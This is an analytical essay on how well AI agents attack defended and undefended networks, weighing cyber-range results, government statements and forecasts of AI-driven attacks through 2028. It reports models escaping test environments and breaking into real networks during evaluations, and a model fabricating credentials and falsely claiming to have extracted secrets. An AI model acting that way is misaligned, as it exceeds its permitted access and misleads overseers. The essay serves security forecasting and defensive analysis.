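GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve the same 30 tasks when the targets were undefended. In matches based on those tasks, their success rates fell to 52, 37 and 35 per cent in the third round, when their opponents still had the repairs they had made in the first two. The time limit may also explain some of the fall.

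Speed made a big difference. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into its opponent's service after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own after 1.2. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants of it, but waited to install all its repairs together and did so after 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost the round.

Both experiments are good evidence that an agent's success rate against a passive target can greatly overstate how it would do against an active one. They are weaker evidence about human security teams, which took no part. CyberArena's agents also fought over individual services and did not have to cross a company network. Its highest-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy, so newer models might attack more successfully. They might also defend better, since the models that attacked well in CyberArena usually defended well too.

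### Is the game over once someone notices?

Hoffmann left out the defender mainly for simplicity, but he also argued that a single intrusion is largely over once the defender notices it. A 2026 exercise casts some doubt on that argument. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tested a government services body and a water company at the same time, using the same methods.

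CISA's team took control of the whole Windows domain at both organisations and reached the systems that each had named as its most sensitive. It succeeded at one even though staff caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and nobody responded.

The attackers were people, and two organisations are a tiny sample. An authorised test can also continue after a detection that would have ended a real intrusion, because the client wants to learn as much as possible. Still, the exercise shows that detecting an attack is not enough to end it, because defenders also have to find everything the intruder controls, and an intruder they have removed may come back another way.

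Hoffmann was also writing about a single intrusion, but a cheap agent can attempt many. Suppose defenders stop 95 per cent of attacks and each attempt costs $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Attacking 100 organisations would cost $16,800 and succeed against five of them on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The attacker could still make a profit despite failing in most of these networks.

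The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. An attacker who tries the same organisation 100 times faces the same staff and much the same software each time, so later attempts add far less to the chance of success than the formula implies. Hoffmann found the same error in planners that kept retrying a failed exploit. Even separate organisations may use the same security product, and if it begins to detect the agent's behaviour, many attacks could fail together. The cost also excludes any people needed to use the access.

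Detection therefore matters much more to a spy who needs one particular organisation than to a criminal who will accept any victim. A criminal who is detected loses only one attempt out of many, unless the detection allows defenders elsewhere to recognise the next one.

### Can defenders automate as freely as attackers?

If agents make attacks take little effort, defenders could respond with their own agents. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers can. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he describes the attacker's problems as "largely technical".

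*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also reports Chismon's argument that an attacking agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or fails. A defending agent often gets no such signal. A failed attack may also do the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can shut down the systems it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

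The experiments with AI defenders give this argument some support. The smaller model that locked itself out on the company network made the kind of mistake Chismon worries about. CyberArena avoided part of the problem by including tests that checked whether each service still worked, but few companies have tests for everything their systems are supposed to do.

Research on automated defence has also inherited an old obstacle, the need to write models or rules by hand. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) uses a hand-written model with 49 attack steps and only two defensive ones, removing an application and restricting a connection. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a more flexible system, in which fixed, hand-written rules respond to unambiguous events and a language model then looks for anything else that needs doing. The rules limit how much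 the system depends on the language model's judgement.

The best reply to Chismon comes from his own agency, the NCSC, whose annual report says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders own the network, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, all of which an intruder has to discover. The report adds that defenders will have to invest to realise this advantage. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

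Another reply is that many useful defensive tasks carry little risk. An agent can look for weaknesses before an attack or summarise reports for a human analyst without touching a live system. Chismon himself recommends starting with tasks like these, and suggests judging each proposed use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An agent that wrongly blocks access to a hospital's records could do as much harm as an intruder, whereas disconnecting one laptop by mistake may interrupt an employee's work for an hour.

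Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite contests between AI agents in which Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. This is a limited reply, because a small difference might not reach statistical significance and the contests used simple environments where mistakes harmed no one.

The two positions are compatible if Chismon is right about 2026 and the annual report is right about what defenders could eventually achieve. But finding weaknesses faster helps only if someone fixes them. The NCSC reported that even attackers linked to governments often used vulnerabilities that already had a patch, which their victims had not installed soon enough. Better AI models will not by themselves give an organisation the staff to make repairs or the willingness to interrupt its work for them.

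### Large and untidy networks

Older tools had trouble with large networks because someone had to describe every machine, and reinforcement learning agents practised in simulators that were much smaller and tidier than a company's network. Language model agents can explore networks for themselves, but they can still fail on large ones. In one set of eight networks without any defenders, the attacking agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* solved all the small and medium ones but captured only 67 of the 164 flags overall, so the flags it missed were in the larger networks. The 60-minute limit probably contributed to these misses.

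Other results are more favourable to the agents. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system that outperformed nine of ten human participants in a pentest of a university network with 8,000 hosts. That network is far larger than any test network the older tools handled. But a pentest has the owner's permission, so the result is better evidence that agents can cope with large networks than that they can evade defenders.

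Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that 17 of the 18 models tested got into the target network, but only Claude Mythos completed the test. Four of the 18 gained full control of the domain, and another four got as far as moving between machines. The consultancy calls its target a "production-grade enterprise network" and judged the models by the network's own logs, which guards against agents that report false successes. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject and urges the United States to speed up its work on both AI attack and AI defence. Its results still suggest that getting into a network was much easier for these models than finishing an attack.

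Agents have also broken into real networks by accident. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. Booz Allen describes a more sophisticated case in July, in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network.

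Nobody had prepared these networks for the agents, so these incidents are direct evidence that the agents' skills can transfer. The incidents also show that an untidy network can be easier to enter than a carefully built range, because a forgotten password may be enough. Similarly, a defensive UK government project called DROMOS used AI to look for weaknesses in live government networks and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. However, a potential issue is not a completed intrusion, and an agent that gets in easily may still struggle to find its target in a large organisation.

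### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely, according to Booz Allen's summary. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes in its *November cyber roundup* that Anthropic also said its model had made up usernames and passwords and had claimed to have extracted secret information that was public. Critics complained that the report lacked the detail outside experts needed to confirm it.

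The errors resemble the false flags that Peng and colleagues found in tests, so this weakness carried over from test networks to real attacks. An attacker who cannot trust an agent's reports has to check them, which limits how many targets a small group can handle. But the campaign took place more than a year before the Zero Energy results, and the models available to attackers have improved since.

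For much of 2026, capability seemed to be rising faster than the number of attacks. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that cyberattacks had not risen comparably. In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation keep pace with the number of vulnerabilities being found.

The NCSC then said on 24 November that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using agent software built for authorised testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026)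 adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

The statements do not necessarily conflict. Investigators may need weeks to recognise that an attack involved AI, so a rise that began in September would hardly have been visible that month. The statements also cover different things, and AI-assisted attacks can increase without a rise in the total if criminals use agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. The NCSC's public statement supports the conclusion that there was an increase, but it gave no figures for its size.

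The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses being exploited was new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster than people, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

### Do the old obstacles still protect anyone?

One reading of these events is that defended networks still resist attack and the tests overstate the danger. The NCSC said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI defenders sharply reduced attackers' success in both experiments, and the attacks reported in November were easy to detect. Attackers also rely on old weaknesses and noisy tools, which they would presumably have less reason to do if agents could defeat well-defended companies as reliably as they defeated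 Zero Energy.

The absence of sophisticated attacks is only weak evidence that agents could not carry them out, because criminals have no reason to use their best methods while simple ones work. Criminals may also lack the access AISI had to the strongest models with the safeguards turned off.

Alternatively, many networks may be so poorly defended that the remaining obstacles seldom matter. AISI concluded in April that Claude Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI meant this as a limit on what its test had shown, but plenty of real organisations may fit the description. One of the two organisations in CISA's exercise had a security team that never responded.

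This second reading fits the attacks of autumn 2026 better. To cause more incidents, agents needed to find neglected weaknesses quickly and cheaply, not to outwit skilled defenders or invent new methods. The first reading is more plausible for organisations that patch promptly and have staff who act on alerts, though CISA's exercise suggests that even a fast response may not stop a capable intruder.

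The number of organisations in each group is unknown, and so is the agents' failure rate. Public reports mostly describe attacks that succeeded or that someone caught. If 20 organisations reported successful intrusions, the attackers might have tried 25 targets or 20,000, which would mean a success rate of 80 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Attackers have no reason to publish their failures, and many victims prefer to keep quiet. Earlier researchers rarely checked their predictions against real attacks. Agents now carry out real attacks, but nobody outside the attackers' own groups has a complete record of them.

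## How should this history change forecasts?

The older tools stalled mainly because they lacked knowledge of attacks and of the networks they were used against. Language models have supplied much of that knowledge, at least in test networks, so the older tools' failures are weak evidence that agents will stall at planning an attack. The history gives more reason to distrust confident predictions about real companies, because researchers still rarely check them.

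### Two early forecasts

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, though 62 per cent of respondents in a survey at a security conference expected one within 12 months.

Brundage and colleagues' main argument was that automation would weaken the trade-off between an attack's scale and its effectiveness. For example, a generic phishing email reaches thousands of people but fools very few, while a convincing personal one takes skilled work. They expected that more people would be able to attack, that they would attack more often, and that more targets would be worth the effort. This fits autumn 2026 well, when the NCSC attributed agents' advantage to speed, thoroughness and low cost. But the five-year forecast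 period had ended in early 2023, when most published attack agents still worked only in simulators.

They also listed features that made a task suitable for the AI of the time, such as a perfect simulation, quick signals of progress, plenty of data on people doing it well, or little need for common sense. Breaking into an unfamiliar network had few of these features. A forecaster who applied the list would have expected slow progress, and would have been right for about five years. The list became a much worse guide once language models had learned general knowledge from text.

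A narrower prediction by Brundage and colleagues, that attackers would imitate people's voices, came true quickly. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) reports that in late 2019 a criminal used a cloned voice to obtain $243,000 from a British energy company.

Buchanan and colleagues, at Georgetown University, asked which stages of an attack machine learning would help with. They called it "overhyped yet important" and argued that attackers would adopt it only if it was simpler, cheaper or more effective than the automation they already had. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, had caused billions of dollars of damage without machine learning. This argument has held up. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on familiar methods such as known flaws and stolen login details, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

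Their prediction that machine learning would not "fundamentally alter" the stages of an attack in the near to medium term is harder to score. The stages are the same as in 2020. But according to CovertSwarm's *Rise against the machine* (2025), Anthropic said AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign it reported in 2025. Whether that counts as a fundamental change depends on the definition, and the prediction had no end date.

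Buchanan and colleagues were less accurate about which technique attackers would use. They thought reinforcement learning had the most long-term potential because it had produced programs that could plan in complicated games. They also discussed GPT-3, an early language model, but for writing deceptive emails rather than planning attacks. Their prediction was partly right, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, but the general knowledge that made agents useful came from the language models themselves.

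Some earlier researchers expected a shortage of training data to hold attackers back. An attacker would have to break into a target's network before training a system on it, and by then would hardly need the training. Language model agents avoid this problem because they can explore an unfamiliar network during the attack.

British government forecasts have been less likely to be wrong, but also less useful. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In a later assessment of the period to 2027, it expected AI to make "elements" of intrusion more effective and efficient. Almost any progress would make these forecasts correct, so they did little to help organisations decide how much to spend on defence.

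The 2018 and 2020 forecasters explained why attackers would want automation better than they predicted when it would work or which method would provide it. Two reports are a small sample, but today's forecasters could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the next advance will come from a better version of current agents.

### Will automation stall again?

Attack graphs, planners and reinforcement learning all stalled, so a forecaster might expect language model agents to stall too. The forecaster would be treating the earlier methods as a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and assuming that the agents will turn out the same way.

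Game-playing AI is another reference class, and it suggests the opposite, that AI tends to arrive earlier than expected. Buchanan and colleagues recalled that less than two years before a computer beat the best Go players, some experts had thought such a victory was a decade away. Observers expected machine learning to need five years to win at the video game StarCraft II, but it took 18 months. However, Brundage and colleagues warned that researchers often study a task heavily because it is tractable, so success at games may be a poor guide to success elsewhere.

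How much the earlier failures should change a forecast depends on why those attempts stalled and whether the cause is still there. If a car fails to start three times because of a flat battery, those failures are weak evidence about whether it will start with a new one. They would be much stronger evidence if the fuel tank had also been empty and nobody had filled it.

Reliance on hand-written attack knowledge and fixed sets of actions held back all three earlier methods. The newest agents have solved a test network without either, so these are the weakest reasons to expect agents to stall as the earlier methods did. A forecaster who still expects agents to stall for these reasons needs evidence from the agents themselves, such as repeated failures on unfamiliar in-house software.

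This history gives forecasters a strong reason to account for missing validation. Attack graphs had existed for 17 years when Sommestad and Sandström published a test of a leading tool's predictions against human attackers and found them badly wrong. Nobody has published a comparable check of whether an agent's score on a cyber range predicts its success against companies, so forecasts based on those scores could be wrong by a similar margin.

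Defenders remain an obstacle, but earlier researchers mostly left them out of their models, so none of the old tools stalled because a defender stopped it. The history is therefore a good reason to ask how agents perform against defenders, but it offers almost no evidence on the question.

### Twelve successes on one network

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a system that succeeds on a test network will succeed on a real one. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs attacked one another's systems while defending their own. Brundage and colleagues report that the winner then did poorly against human experts, and two years after the contest they still knew of no documented AI-based attack outside research.

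GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are more impressive, but a short calculation shows how much they support. Let p be the model's true chance of success in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes is p¹². The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives a lower bound of 76 per cent on its success rate. Counting its interrupted twelfth run as a failure reduces the bound to 66 per cent.

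AISI could raise the lower bound to 95 per cent with 59 successes in a row, which would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. But those runs would provide no evidence about other networks. In a sample of networks, Zero Energy counts as one success in one trial, for which the same formula gives a lower bound of 5 per cent. Even that bound assumes AISI picked the network at random from those the forecaster cares about, but AISI built it for the test. One successful attack on each of ten randomly chosen company networks would give a bound of 74 per cent, and would be far more informative than another 100 runs on Zero Energy.

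### How fast are agents improving?

AISI measures progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given probability. For example, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The safety research firm Lyptus Research separately found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

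These differences become large when a forecaster extends them over two years.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 5 times |
| 8 months | 8 times |
| 5.7 months | 19 times |
| 4.7 months | 34 times |

AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The longest task in AISI's tests would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview always solves tasks of that length, so the tests can no longer measure how much further its abilities extend. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

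The finding that progress has been fast is more reliable than any exact figure. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model moves that estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from tests of software skills by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.

The horizon depends heavily on the test. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes a June 2025 estimate that the best models had a horizon of six minutes at 50 per cent success, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus Research estimated about three hours for two models released that month. Much of this tenfold gap probably comes from differences between the tests, since Peters gave the models a single attempt and Lyptus Research allowed them two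 million tokens. AISI has also found that raising the compute limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

The largest network in Lippmann and Ingols's 2005 review had 17 hosts, and a year later Ou and colleagues built attack graphs for 1,000 hosts. As a trend, that is a doubling about every two months, faster than any of the estimates above. This growth changed security practice very little because network size was no longer what limited the tools. Cyber time horizons could mislead forecasters in the same way if defenders turn out to be the main obstacle, because the tasks used to measure them don't include defenders.

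### Why small gains can look like a jump

If steps are independent and the first failure ends the attack, the chance of completing a 32-step attack such as The Last Ones is the per-step success rate raised to the power of 32.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 99 per cent would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it would make the whole attack almost four times as likely to succeed. Forecasters who track only completed attacks will therefore see almost no progress for a long time, followed by an apparently sudden jump.

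Real attacks rarely end at the first failure. Suppose an agent attempts a 32-step attack, succeeds at 95 per cent of steps on the first try, and finds another way after 60 per cent of its failures. Its success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, which raises its chance of completing the attack from 19 to 52 per cent. If it recovers from 80 per cent of failures, the chance is 72 per cent. These gains come entirely from noticing failures and trying something else, since the first-try success rate stays at 95 per cent.

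Recovery also breaks the assumption of independence. An agent that fails at one step may learn something that helps with the next, or lose a password it needs ten steps later. Retrying a failed method may not raise the chance of success, as Hoffmann showed for exploits.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 19 per cent of the time. The completion rate is the same as for 32 steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, but only progress on the hard step will raise it. Some results on The Last Ones look more like the case with one hard step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls happen because a model lacks the skill for a particular step or because it has trouble sustaining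 a long attack.

Mythos Preview's first results don't fit the simple formula very well either. Under that formula, an agent that completes 30 per cent of attacks should average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, and the token limit may have ended some of them early.

The formula helps explain why success can rise suddenly, but forecasters should not use it to estimate a model's reliability from its completion rate. The logs are better evidence of reliability because they show where attempts ended and how often the agent recovered.

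### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC's current forecasts are mostly about what attackers will do rather than what AI can do. In November 2026 it judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin reports. It also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. The head of the NCSC also expected attackers to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

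These forecasts are plausible partly because they don't require a major advance. Attackers already use agents against neglected weaknesses, and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. A single ransomware attack would also be enough to fulfill the infrastructure forecast.

The wording of these forecasts will make them difficult to score. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that chooses its own targets, or an ordinary program that a criminal wrote with an AI assistant. States hide their operations, so outsiders may never know whether they use AI "routinely". The NCSC ties terms such as "highly likely" to set ranges of probability, but news reports can lose the distinctions between these terms. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) has "likely" in its opening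 sentence, and the headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, gives no probability.

The NCSC also made these forecasts about a month before AISI published the Zero Energy results, which it then called "a major step change". These results should raise estimates of what the best agents can do by 2028, but they have less effect on forecasts about attackers because attackers may not have access to those agents.

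In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the current gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. June is probably the better guide for network attacks, because the seven-month gap came from AISI's ranges. AISI warns that open models may not reproduce the most recent jumps in capability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested the open model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading US closed models.

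The cost of attacks is unlikely to protect many targets. The American think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but worried that the rising cost of running the best models would favour well-funded attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy were already cheap enough for ordinary criminals. AISI put the price of a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, although neither finished the attack on average.

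### Forecasting the parts separately

Many forecasts combine several questions that need different evidence. Suppose someone wants to know whether, by the end of 2028, criminals will routinely use agents to break into companies with competent security teams. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The best agents can break into a typical company network that nobody is watching | 0.95 |
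| They can still do so when a competent team responds | 0.4 |
| Criminals get access to agents that good | 0.8 |
| Criminals routinely use them on such companies instead of easier targets | 0.5 |

Multiplying these gives a probability of about 15 per cent. If the forecaster had put the first condition at 0.6 before the Zero Energy results, the forecast would have been about 10 per cent, so even a spectacular result on an undefended network raises it by only five percentage points. A convincing test against human defenders that raised the second condition from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the forecast from 15 to 30 per cent.

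The breakdown also separates capability from use. An agent may be able to break into a well-defended company long before criminals try it, because criminals have easier targets.

There is no standard discount to apply to scores from tests without defenders. When AI agents defended the networks in experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the results ranged from complete protection to no benefit. A wide range of probabilities for defended networks reflects this evidence better than cutting every score in half.

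Forecasters should also expect any benchmark they rely on to become outdated quickly. AISI's February trend was out of date within a few months, and models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Predicting that agents will fail a particular test for years is therefore risky. It is safer to predict what will happen once they pass it, such as whether incidents will rise or whether the same agents will fail when evaluators add defenders.

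### Evidence that should change a forecast

Some results would be much more informative than another perfect score on an undefended range.

| Observation | How the forecast should move |
|---|---|
| Agents keep succeeding when skilled people defend the network | Sharply up for well-defended companies |
| Success collapses when skilled people defend the network | Down for well-defended companies, with little change for neglected ones |
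| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | Up for criminal use, with little change for what the best agents can do |
| The gap between open and closed models grows beyond ten months | Down for criminal use in the near term |
| The cost of success rises much faster than the size of the network | Down for large companies |
| Investigators trace a growing share of serious incidents to agents | Up for use, even if the methods are old |

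The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, which gives forecasters a baseline for later years. A rise in that number would by itself be weak evidence of AI's effect, because attacks can increase for other reasons. It would be stronger evidence if investigators also reported how the attackers had worked.

A year without a publicly confirmed case of an agent defeating a competent security team should only moderately lower the estimated probability that agents can do so. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50 per cent and assumes that a public report has a 40 per cent chance of confirming a case within a year if agents have this ability, and no chance if they don't. After a year without such a report, the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1), or about 38 per cent. It would fall even less if victims and investigators kept most cases secret.
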